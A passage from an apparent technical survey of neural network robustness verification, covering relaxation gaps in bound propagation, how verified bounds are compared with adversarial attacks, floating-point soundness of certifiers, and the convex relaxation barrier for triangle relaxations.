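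The slopes cause the rest of the error. With lower slopes of 0, the bound after every block is exactly 1. IBP is also exact for this chain. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) similarly concludes that applying the linear approximation to fewer layers may sometimes give tighter bounds.

Keeping the best bound found so far, as Luna does, weakens the loop. *BernBRS* (2026), a verifier for networks with polynomial activation functions, keeps the best of the extreme values that appear at each layer during back-substitution. Both methods help only to the extent that one of the available bounds is tight.

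### Separate worst cases added together

Even with exact intervals and the best possible lines, bounding operations one at a time can be very expensive. Consider

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

on a ball of radius ρ, the set of points where this sum is at most ρ². The exact maximum is ρ² by definition. But each coordinate can reach ρ if all the others are zero, so the largest value of each square is also ρ². A verifier that bounds the squares separately and adds the results gets dρ². With 100 coordinates, the bound is 100 times too high.

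Bounding each x² from above with a line does no better. A line that lies above x² at both −ρ and ρ is at least ρ² at each end. Its value at the midpoint is the average of the two, so it is at least ρ² there too, although x² is zero. At the centre of the ball, every coordinate is at the midpoint of its interval, so the d lines sum to at least dρ². The same thing happened with two ReLUs, whose upper lines both had their largest error at (0, 0).

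Ataei proves a general version. It concerns the second-order part of a computation, which is what remains of each operation after subtracting its value and its linear approximation at the unperturbed input. This remainder and its gradient are both zero at the unperturbed input. Write rₒ for the remainder of operation o, including the weight with which it enters the output. The verifier computes an interval for each quantity that enters the operation, which together form a box, and replaces rₒ by an affine function that is at least as large on this box. Ataei's Proposition 17 states that any bound U obtained in this way satisfies

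U ≥ Σₒ max{0, the largest average of rₒ over two opposite corners of its box}.

The proof applies the earlier argument about lines to every operation. A function of one variable whose second derivative is at least κ ≥ 0 on an interval of half-width ω contributes at least ½κω² to the sum. A product of two quantities with half-widths ω₁ and ω₂ contributes ω₁ω₂ times the absolute value of its weight. Contributions from operations whose weights have opposite signs don't cancel. For example, a network that computes xy twice and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs zero, but bounding the two products separately gives an upper bound of at least 2ω₁ω₂.

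The true maximum is a single joint maximum, since one input has to serve all the operations. Ataei's Corollary 18 compares the two on a ball of radius ρ, for operations of one variable with constant non-negative second derivatives κₒ. Let gₒ be the gradient of operation o's input with respect to the perturbation, and let Q be the matrix Σₒ κₒgₒgₒᵀ. Then

exact maximum = ½ρ² λ_max(Q) and U ≥ ½ρ² tr(Q).

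Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and tr, the trace, is the sum of all eigenvalues. The eigenvalues measure how strongly the function curves along perpendicular directions. An actual input reaches the largest value by moving the full radius along the direction with the largest curvature. The separate bounds add the contributions of all directions, as if the input could move the full radius along each one at once.

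The ratio tr(Q)/λ_max(Q), called the effective rank, is the least factor by which separate bounds overestimate the second-order maximum. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank of Q. For the sum of squares, Q is twice the identity matrix and the effective rank is d. If all d operations square the same coordinate instead, Q has one non-zero eigenvalue and the effective rank is 1. A single input is then the worst case for every operation, so adding up the separate worst cases causes no overestimate. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.5. The variance in layer normalization is a sum of squares over hundreds of coordinates, so its effective rank is near the upper end of this range.

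Better slopes cannot remove this error, although they removed the whole error in the chain of ReLU blocks. However a line is tilted, if it lies above the function at both ends of an interval, its value at the midpoint is at least the average of the function's values at the two ends. For a single layer of operations, the lower bound on U therefore holds for all slopes. In deeper networks, the slopes in later layers also affect the weight that back-substitution gives to each earlier operation. Ataei shows that if those slopes approach the true derivatives as the radius shrinks, the leading term of the lower bound, which is proportional to ρ², still does not depend on them.

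The result does not extend directly to complete outputs, because these usually have a linear part. For example, on a ball of radius 0.01 around zero, the function 10x₁ + (x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²) has an exact maximum of 0.1 + 0.0001 = 0.1001. Bounding the squares separately gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, which is only about 10 percent too high, although the effective rank is 100. The proposition guarantees only that the squares contribute at least 0.01 to the bound at the unperturbed input, where the linear part is zero. Since 0.01 is below the exact maximum of the whole output, this does not prove a gap. Ataei therefore offers the effective rank only as an interpretation of why linear bounds are loose on whole attention heads.

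The second-order part still matters on its own, because several transformer blocks can be verified by approximating each one with a linear function and bounding the remainder. The proposition does apply to these remainders. In Ataei's measurements on GPT-2 blocks, the looseness of CROWN's bounds closely followed the predicted excess.

### Measured growth with depth and radius

In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) study how the error depends on depth and radius. They replace every ReLU in a network with its upper line, computed from IBP intervals, which produces a single affine function they call the fully relaxed network. They feed the same input to both networks and take the largest difference between corresponding outputs. This distance is not the relaxation gap U − M, because U and M are maxima that may occur at different inputs, and two functions can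 be far apart at most inputs and still have the same maximum.

Papamichail and colleagues use the distance at one input, the origin, as a lower bound on the worst distance. Their upper bound is the largest upper end of IBP's output intervals, which is valid because both networks' outputs lie between zero and that number. The formula for the relaxed network contains a product of matrices, one per layer, each made of that layer's weights scaled by the slopes of the upper lines. They conclude that the error grows exponentially with depth if every entry of every scaled matrix has absolute value at least 1.

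This condition is not enough to guarantee growth, because entries of opposite sign can cancel. A matrix whose two rows are both (2, −2) satisfies it, yet the product of two such matrices is zero. The condition is also not met in the paper's experiment, where the weights lie in [−1, 1] and the slopes never exceed 1, so any growth there must come from summing the contributions of many neurons.

The experiment used 30 random networks with 1 to 30 hidden layers of 2 to 100 neurons each. The networks took 100 inputs, and the lines were valid for perturbations of up to 0.025 around the origin. On a logarithmic scale, the average distance grew roughly exponentially with depth. The distance divided by the upper bound also grew, about linearly, which the paper takes as evidence that larger outputs alone don't explain the increase. However, the 100,000 test inputs came from the whole cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰,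 and practically none of them lie in the small box on which the upper lines are valid. The averages therefore mostly describe lines extended far beyond their intervals and are weak evidence about the error on the perturbation set.

To measure the effect of the radius, Papamichail and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons for handwritten digits and one with two hidden layers for pictures of clothing. They picked one image per class, increased the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and drew 10,000 inputs from the box at each radius. In this experiment, the samples lie where the lines are valid. The average distance grew linearly with the radius for every class.

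Linear growth would be expected from the error w/2 on [−w, w]. If the gap also grows linearly at small radii, it remains a fixed share of the range of motion however small the perturbation, because that range usually shrinks in proportion to the radius too. An error proportional to ρ², as in the sum of squares, becomes negligible relative to the range. But pixel values in this experiment run from 0 to 1, and the smallest non-zero radius is 0.1. At much smaller radii many ReLUs are stable and contribute no error, an effect the experiment cannot show with steps of 0.1.

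The paper also reports how often the two networks choose different classes. This share rises steeply beyond some radius and approaches 1 from a radius of about 0.5. A verifier uses the relaxation only to bound scores, not to classify images, so this share does not measure how often verification fails.

The paper reverses the usual meanings of "sound" and "complete". It calls convex relaxations complete but unsound because they include outputs that the network cannot produce. In the usual terms they are sound but incomplete, and the paper notes that the exact method would also certify as robust every region that the relaxation certifies.

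A more serious problem is its Proposition 2.2, which states that IBP gives the smallest interval containing the network's outputs. The rotation network is a counterexample, with outputs in [15, 17] and an IBP interval of [0, 32]. The proof fails in the step from one layer to the next. IBP finds the smallest box around the image of the previous box, but the previous box already contains points that no input produces. The upper bound on the distance still holds, because it only requires the interval to contain the outputs. However, the normalized error is meant to divide by the size of the output range, but it divides by the IBP interval's size, which can be too large by a factor that grows with depth.

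The error can shrink with depth instead of growing exponentially. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* analyses networks with d neurons per layer, no biases, and all weights equal to 1/dᵖ. When all the ReLUs are active, each layer multiplies the width of an interval by d · d⁻ᵖ = d¹⁻ᵖ. With 100 neurons, this factor is 0.1 for p = 1.5 and 10 for p = 0.5. As depth increases, the error of the linear relaxation approaches zero if p is above 1, and grows without bound if p is below 1, the input is random and the radius is large enough.

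In the first case, the network's outputs shrink along with the error, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a more useful bound. A bound with a gap of 0.001 is useless if the outputs' range of motion is 0.0001. To compare networks of different depths, we therefore need the range of motion as well as the gap in output units.

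## How bounds are compared with the results of attacks

The toy examples so far had a known exact maximum, so the relaxation gap was easy to read off. For a trained network, researchers usually have only the measured gap, which is the sum of the relaxation gap and the attack's shortfall:

U − A = (U − M) + (M − A).

Suppose a verifier gives an upper bound U = 5, and the largest value an attack finds is A = 1. The measured gap of 4 could come mostly from the relaxation or mostly from the attack, depending on the true maximum M. If M is 1.2, nearly all of the gap comes from the relaxation, and a better verifier could remove that part. If M is 4.8, the bound is almost exact, and the attack has missed a much worse input.

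The measured gap between a bound and an attack's result is the bound's distance above the true maximum plus the attack's distance below it. Neither distance can be negative, so each is at most the measured gap. A small measured gap therefore proves that the bound is tight and that the attack came close to the maximum.

Comparisons between two verifiers can be informative even when the measured gaps are large. If both use the same attacked value, the difference between their measured gaps equals the difference between their relaxation gaps. The ratio of the measured gaps, however, can be far from the ratio of the relaxation gaps. For example, if the measured gaps are 4 and 3 and the attack falls 2.5 short of the true worst case, the relaxation gaps are 1.5 and 0.5. The first verifier is then three times as loose as the second, although its measured gap is only a third larger.

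In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use attacks and verified bounds to bracket the largest discrepancy, over a perturbation set, between parts of a language model and simpler networks trained to imitate them. In GPT-2, the verified upper bound on this discrepancy rises in later layers. They argue that the verifier is not the cause, because the value that attacks reach rises too. This evidence partly supports their conclusion. Suppose the attack value A rises from 1 to 3 and the upper bound U rises from 2 to 20. The true maximum M must have risen, since it was at most 2 and is now at least 3. But it could have risen by as little as 1 or as much as 19, so most of the increase in the bound could still be relaxation gap.

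### Measures of the gap and their dependence on the radius

Researchers report the distance between bounds and attacks in several ways, and one small function is enough to compare most of them. Take the earlier sum of squares with a linear term, minus 1:

g(x) = −1 + 10x₁ + (x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²),

on a ball of radius ρ around zero. The claim is g ≤ 0. The exact maximum is −1 + 10ρ + ρ², and gradient ascent finds it easily, so A = M and the whole measured gap is relaxation gap. A verifier that bounds the squares separately gets U = −1 + 10ρ + 100ρ². At the radii below, the exact minimum is −1 − 10ρ + ρ², so the range of motion is 20ρ.

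| Radius ρ | A = M | U | U − A | U/A | (U − A) / range of motion | Claim g ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.90 | −0.89 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5% | proved |
| 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% | proved |
| 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −2.3 | 40% | undecided |
| 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.64 | 1.43 | 7.6 | 59% | refuted |

The simplest measure is the difference U − A. In terms of margins, it is the smallest attacked margin minus the certified lower bound. At radius 0.08, the difference is 0.19 − (−0.44) = 0.63. It is in units of the network's scores, which are arbitrary. Multiplying all weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes the difference ten times as large without changing any classification, so a difference of 0.63 on one network can be worse than a difference of 6 on another.

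The ratio U/A has no units, but it depends on where zero lies. In the table it drops below 1 and then becomes negative, although U is a valid upper bound at every radius. The ratio becomes meaningful if both numbers are measured from the unperturbed output. That output is −1 here, so the ratio becomes (U + 1)/(A + 1), which rises steadily from 1.10 to 2.17. Ataei reports ratios only for the remainders left after linearizing transformer blocks, and these remainders are zero at the unperturbed input by construction.

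Dividing the gap by the range of motion removes both problems. The exact range is also unknown, so Ataei replaces it with a proven or attained lower limit. This makes the denominator too small, while using A in place of M makes the numerator too large. Both errors raise the relative gap, so its true value is at most the reported one. In the table, the gap grows with ρ² and the range with ρ, so the relative gap is proportional to the radius and means little unless the radius is also given.

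Ataei also reports the gap relative to the spread of the values that an attention head averages. Suppose these values lie between −1 and 5, the perturbation can move the head's output by 0.1, and the gap is 0.05. The gap is then half of the range of motion but less than 1 percent of the spread. The bound is precise compared with the outputs the head could produce in general, but it is a poor estimate of how much this perturbation matters, which depends on the first figure.

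A comparison of radii avoids choosing one radius in advance. Let r_cert be the largest radius at which the verifier proves the claim, and r_att the smallest at which an attack refutes it. In the example, U reaches zero at r_cert = 0.062 and M at r_att = 0.099, a ratio of 1.6. The distance between them depends on the gap and on how steeply M rises:

r_att − r_cert = (gap at r_cert) / (average slope of M between the two radii) = 0.378/10.2 = 0.037.

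If M rose ten times as steeply from r_cert onwards, the same gap would separate the two radii by only a tenth of this distance. The gap in output units can therefore be large even when the radii are nearly equal. The formula holds when the attack is exact. A weaker attack makes r_att too large and exaggerates the difference between the radii.

For a whole test set, the usual measure is attacked accuracy minus certified accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack succeeds on 100 of these, and the verifier proves 700 robust. Attacked accuracy is then 85 percent and certified accuracy is 70 percent. The difference of 15 percent is the share of images left undecided, so the true share of robust images lies between 70 and 85 percent.

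The undecided share doesn't always grow with the radius. Few claims are undecided at a tiny radius, because even a loose bound proves nearly all of them, or at a very large radius, because the attack refutes nearly all of them. In the table, the gap is largest at radius 0.12, but the claim is undecided only at 0.08.

A method can therefore reduce the gap without certifying any more inputs. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) compares two ways of bounding synthetic attention models with 32 keys. The new method reduced the average gap from 0.653 to 0.532, but neither method certified any of the 600 trials. Subtracting the reported averages gives an average margin under attack of only 0.066, so the gap would have to shrink to about a tenth of its size for a typical trial to be certified.

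On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the method certified more images than CROWN at all three radii tested. The share of certified images rose from 73.8 percent with CROWN to 91.6 percent at radius 0.02, from 20.3 to 77.8 percent at 0.03, and from 0.2 to 26.0 percent at 0.05. The reported improvement therefore depends on the choice of radius, ranging from about 18 percentage points at 0.02 to 57.5 at 0.03.

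### Which inputs count

These percentages also have an unusual denominator, because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the digit classifiers only on images that the network classifies correctly, as they clearly state. For their larger models, they also included misclassified images and counted them as uncertified. At radius 0.02, their method certifies 12.9 percent of correctly classified images for a classifier of all ten digits, and 14.0 percent of all test images for one of the larger models, which classifies pictures of clothing. These two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

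Multiplying the certified share of correctly classified inputs by the network's ordinary accuracy gives its certified accuracy. If a network is right on 80 percent of inputs and the verifier certifies 70 percent of those, certified accuracy is 56 percent. With an attacked accuracy of 60 percent, 4 percent of all inputs are undecided. Subtracting 70 instead of 56 would give −10 percent, because the two rates have different denominators. This mistake is harder to notice when the result is positive. Rates on correctly classified inputs also don't reflect any accuracy a network loses in becoming easier to verify.

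Time limits also affect the undecided share. In their comparison with a branch-and-bound verifier, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi gave the verifier 600 seconds per image and counted timeouts and memory failures as uncertified. That is fair for a practical comparison, but images left undecided this way don't show how tight the verifier's final bound would have been.

### Finding out whether the attack is at fault

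The easiest check is to run the attack from more starting points. If a random start leads to the exact maximum with probability p, then n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent, 100 starts all miss it 37 percent of the time, and 500 starts all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But p is unknown and can be far smaller. When A stops rising after many restarts, the attack may have found the maximum, or the maximum may lie in a region that very few starts reach.

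Using several kinds of starting point helps more than repeating one kind. For attention heads, Ataei starts from the unperturbed tokens, from 24 random points on the edge of the perturbation set, and from points taken from the solution of the relaxation, since an actual input near the relaxation's worst point may also be bad. A second check is to run a stronger algorithm and see whether A changes.

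Lowering the bound is another way to locate the error. If U falls and A stays the same, the whole decrease was relaxation gap. On 144 heads of GPT-2, Ataei split the perturbation set into smaller cases and reduced the median distance between bound and attack from 8.7 to 2.0 percent of the range of motion, while the attacked values didn't change. The attack's shortfall can be at most the remaining distance.

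Only an exact reference settles the question. For ReLU networks, the standard one is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output y by a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

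y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, they describe the triangle that linear relaxations use. A solver starts with this relaxation and splits the problem into cases by setting switches such as a to 0 or 1, until its upper bound equals the objective value at an actual input.

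Tjeng and colleagues used this method to check networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, far more than earlier exact verifiers could handle. For one classifier of handwritten digits and a radius of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved the others robust, so attacked and certified accuracy were both 95.62 percent. On every kind of network they tried, the solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. Part of any gap measured with that attack on these networks would therefore have come from adversarial examples the attack missed.

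Networks with known exact worst-case values are a biased sample, because the easiest networks to solve exactly are those whose relaxations are already tight. Tjeng and colleagues timed their method on one such network, a digit classifier trained to minimize a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The method took 3.5 seconds per image on average and solved the median image without splitting the problem. The solver tends to run out of time on the networks whose measured gaps most need an exact reference.

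Attention heads have an exact reference in one special case. Ataei perturbs the tokens that a head reads but keeps the token at the reading position fixed, so that its query is constant. Each score sⱼ then depends only on token j. If hⱼ is the contribution of token j's value to the quantity being bounded, the head outputs

g = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

This is at least λ exactly when Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0. Each term of the sum depends only on its own token, and the tokens vary independently, so the program can maximize each term separately and add the maxima. This step is exact here, whereas it caused the whole error in the sum of squares, where the terms shared one perturbation budget. The sum of the maxima falls as λ rises and reaches zero at λ = M.

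For example, suppose that a fixed token has score 0 and value 0, while a second token has either score ln 3 and value 1 or score 0 and value 2. At λ = 1, the fixed token contributes −1. The second contributes 3 · (1 − 1) = 0 or 1 · (2 − 1) = 1, so the sum of the maxima is −1 + 1 = 0 and M = 1. Direct calculation confirms this. The first option gives an output of 3/4, and the second gives the worst case, 2/2 = 1, even though the second token receives less attention under it.

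Ataei computed exact maxima in this way for every head of GPT-2 small. At position four (the fifth token), combining the 144 heads with five prompts and four radii gives 2,880 cases. In every case, local search from many starting points found the exact maximum to within a billionth of the spread of the values that the head averages. The measured gap in these cases therefore comes entirely from the relaxation.

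If the query varies too, no efficient exact method is known. Ataei tried stronger searches, including one that alternates between solving exactly for the other tokens and searching locally over the query. These searches raised the best value by at most 1.4 billionths of the spread, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the attack had come close to the maximum. This evidence doesn't carry over to complete language models, where the search has to work through many layers at once. Experience with ReLU classifiers shows that gradient attacks can miss inputs that matter.

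### Solvers that return invalid bounds

So far, U has been a valid bound, even if a loose one, but a program can also return a number below the exact maximum, which is not a bound. Semidefinite programs optimize over matrices, and their solvers stop when the answer is accurate to some tolerance. In a preliminary run on small synthetic attention heads, Ataei found that the solver's value was below the output at an actual input in 230 of 60,154 semidefinite programs, by up to 0.00066.

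The attack exposed the invalid values. Since A ≤ M ≤ U, a result with U < A proves that there is an error. But a faulty U that lies between A and M passes this test, so at least 230 values are invalid, and there may be more. A weak attack detects fewer such errors, and a bound that is slightly too low makes the measured gap look smaller.

The remedy is to compute a bound that remains valid when the solver's answer is inexact. A one-variable problem shows how. Maximize x subject to 3x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The exact maximum is 1/3. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0,

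x = λ · 3x + (1 − 3λ)x ≤ λ + max(0, 1 − 3λ),

because 3x is at most 1 and x lies between 0 and 1. The best multiplier is 1/3. Suppose the solver returns 0.333 instead and reports this number as the bound, which is too low. The formula adds max(0, 1 − 0.999) = 0.001 and gives 0.334, which is valid. Ataei applies the same idea to the full problem, using known limits on every variable to pay for the solver's error. On GPT-2, this raised the solver's values by a median of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Evaluating the formula causes rounding errors of its own. Ataei's allowance for these is generous, but Ataei acknowledges that it falls short of a rigorous proof with interval arithmetic.

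### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Even a correctly computed bound may not hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it bounds the full-precision output, even though it calculates in floating point itself. It is practically sound if it bounds the output that the deployed system actually produces, which may vary from run to run.

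The order of additions alone can change a network's output. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. If the program subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A network can amplify this difference until it decides the output. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect the order or precision of operations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Deployed systems do vary in these ways, and *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural network computations, attributes this to different orders of summation, operations merged by software, and scheduling.

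*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the best evidence on how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. The certifier multiplies the radius by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change, and certifies an input if its margin is larger than the product. Murray searched for certified inputs that have a differently classified input within the radius when the network runs in single precision.

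For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found such pairs only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii that the models' developers use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none. The relaxation gap helps to explain this. For a claim g ≤ τ, rounding errors must total more than τ − M to break the certificate, where M is the true maximum. A verifier certifies only if its upper bound U is at most τ, so τ − M is at least U − M. An exact verifier may therefore certify an input whose true maximum lies just below the threshold, while a loose one leaves a buffer at least as large as its gap. At tiny radii, this buffer vanishes too.

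The buffer fails if the rounding errors are large. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and a second bias in the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier's constant doesn't depend on biases. But in single precision, numbers near one million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125.

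The alteration lowered the network's accuracy on test images from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classifies differently. The same manipulation of the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole perturbation set and requires the margin to exceed this bound as well. On most of the models tested, this reduces certified accuracy only slightly, and the check still takes milliseconds per image. The method covers networks of affine layers with simple activations such as the ReLU, but not activations whose own evaluation involves rounding, such as softmax.

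Rounding also affects the comparison with attacks, because an attack runs on the floating-point network and A can therefore slightly exceed the maximum of the real-valued network. The chain A ≤ M ≤ U holds only if all three numbers refer to the same function. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, for instance, prove soundness in real arithmetic but compute most of their reported bounds in ordinary floating point. Their gaps of about 0.5 are far larger than the rounding errors of ordinary networks of this size. By contrast, if a gap measured in single precision were only 10⁻⁷, rounding alone could account for it.

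## The limit of relaxing each neuron separately

A fast verifier's bound can be loose because the relaxed problem's maximum is far above the network's own, or because the verifier solves the relaxed problem badly. CROWN, for instance, keeps one lower line for each ReLU where the triangle has two, and chooses its slope by a local rule. If bad solutions were the main cause, better optimization would be enough to tighten the bounds. In 2019, Salman and colleagues solved the relaxed problem exactly to find out which cause matters more.

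### The best bound that triangles allow

Their framework treats a network as a list of equations, one for each layer. Affine equations stay as they are. Each nonlinear equation x = σ(z) becomes a pair of inequalities that keep x above a convex function of z and below a concave one, valid between the bounds already computed for z. The tightest pair uses the largest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU, this pair gives the triangle, and the relaxed problem is then a linear program. IBP, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all fit the framework, with inequalities no tighter than the triangle.

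Some verifiers use Lagrangian duality instead. They allow the equations to be violated, add each violation times a multiplier to the objective, and look for the multipliers that give the best bound. The verifier can then keep the true ReLU in the problem, but Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound is exactly the same as when the ReLU is relaxed. With ReLUs, fixing the multipliers splits the problem into one small problem per neuron, which is to maximize a linear function over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function on the triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph, so replacing the graph with the triangle doesn't change the maximum.

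In the strongest version, LP-ALL, the bounds l and u for each ReLU also come from linear programs, two for each neuron, solved layer by layer. Even α-CROWN cannot beat LP-ALL, because each of its intermediate bounds is at least as loose as the one LP-ALL computes. The value of LP-ALL is therefore a limit for the whole class, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. (Ataei's later result on second-order remainders is a counterpart for smooth operations.)

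### Twenty-two CPU-years of linear programs

LP-ALL is too slow for everyday use. For a network with 10,000 neurons, Salman and colleagues estimated that ten images would take about 11 days. They solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years. For comparison, they also ran Wong and Kolter's fast dual method, which belongs to the same family as Fast-Lin and CROWN.

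They trained networks in three ways: normally, on images altered by PGD attacks (adversarial training), and to minimize the Wong–Kolter bound on the worst-case loss (certified training). The first experiment used small classifiers of handwritten digits. The table gives results, as percentages of all test images, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver is the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, with a one-hour time limit.

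| Training and radius | Certified, fast method | Certified, LP-ALL | Certified, exact solver | Attacked accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| Certified, 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| Certified, 0.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 42.7 |

In the first two rows, about 55 points separate the fast method from the attack, and LP-ALL recovers only about 10 of them. The exact solver certifies a further 17 points in the first row and 27 in the second. The images behind these extra points are robust, but no method in the framework can prove it, so the relaxed problem itself is loose for them. The rest of the difference is unexplained because the exact solver ran out of time.

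In the last row, by contrast, LP-ALL recovers 6.7 of the 7.0 points that the fast method missed, so nearly all the looseness came from solving the relaxed problem badly. Salman and colleagues give this case little weight because the network misclassifies 39 percent of the images even without a perturbation.

The second experiment compared radii on ten images per dataset. The next table shows the mean radius at which PGD found an adversarial example divided by the mean radius that LP-ALL certified. A ratio of 1 would mean the two means are equal.

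| Network | Normal | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits (MNIST)** | | | |
| Convolutional, small | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, width 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional, width 2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Convolutional, width 4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, width 8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | – |
| Convolutional, depth 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Convolutional, depth 2 | 4.9 | 1.6 | – |
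| Fully connected, 9 layers of 500 | 2.7 | 4.5 | – |
| Fully connected, 9 layers of 100 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Fully connected, 2 layers of 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| **Colour photographs (CIFAR-10)** | | | |
| Convolutional, small | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional, width 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Convolutional, width 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Convolutional, width 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

LP-ALL certified a mean radius 5 to 43 percent larger than the fast method did. The largest increase, from 0.0061 to 0.0088, was on the normally trained digit network of depth 2, where the attack needed a radius of 0.043. The smallest increases were within the tolerance of the radius search.

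Certified training lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 1.5 on digits but has no such effect on the colour photographs. Networks with random weights have ratios between 1.9 and 4.5, so training does not cause the barrier. All these ratios also include the amount by which the attack falls short of the true worst case, and ten images are a small sample.

Salman and colleagues concluded that there is an inherent barrier to tight verification for methods that relax each neuron separately. The evidence supports this for most of the networks they tested, but the conclusion does not extend to verification in general, since the exact solver got past the barrier on the same networks. Their framework also does not cover semidefinite relaxations, bounds on a network's rate of change, or methods that split the problem into cases. They added that the barrier may not matter if training can produce networks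 on which the relaxation is accurate.

### Functions that triangles never bound exactly

Many different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. The experiments could not determine whether every function has some network on which the triangle relaxation is exact.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that this is false. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. They then ask which continuous piecewise linear functions have at least one finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise:

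| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | IBP | yes | no | no |
| One | DeepPoly, lower slope fixed at 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| One | Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| One | All ReLUs of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |
| Several | Triangle | no | no | no |

Each "no" means that some function in the class has no such network. An earlier theorem by Mirman and colleagues shows that the absolute value is one such function for IBP with one input. Replacing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with another ReLU network for |x| therefore cannot make every interval bound exact.

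With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails for the larger of two numbers. The obvious network is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie in [0, 1], then x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and the upper line for the ReLU is ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. Adding x₂ gives ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which is 3/2 at (1, 1), while the exact maximum is 1. The exact maximum is easy to find because the function never decreases in either input, so its maximum on any box is at the upper corner.

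No other network avoids the problem. The proof has four steps:

1. A finite ReLU network bends along finitely many line segments in the plane. Some small square centred on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ therefore contains no bends except along the diagonal.
2. On this square, Baader and colleagues replace the whole network with an affine function plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂). They prove that this never loosens the triangle bounds.
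3. The only formula of this form that equals the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
4. The triangle relaxation of that formula is loose on the square, so the original network's was at least as loose.

On a square of side s, the bound is s/2 too high and the output varies by s. So every network that computes the maximum exactly has some square on which the gap is at least half the output's range.

However, that gap can be tiny in output units, because the square may be tiny. Baader and colleagues cite an older theorem that any continuous function on a bounded domain can be approximated by a network on which even IBP is accurate to within any chosen error. The impossibility result therefore rules out exact bounds but still allows close ones, though the network may have to be enormous.

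### Keeping track of a neuron's inputs

The triangle describes a ReLU only by its input z and its output y, leaving out how z depends on the neurons of the previous layer. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) include this dependence. They still relax one neuron at a time, but they treat y = ReLU(w·x + b) as a function of all the inputs x and compute the smallest convex region containing its graph when x varies in a box.

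For y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [0, 1]², their theorem gives two upper bounds:

y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂.

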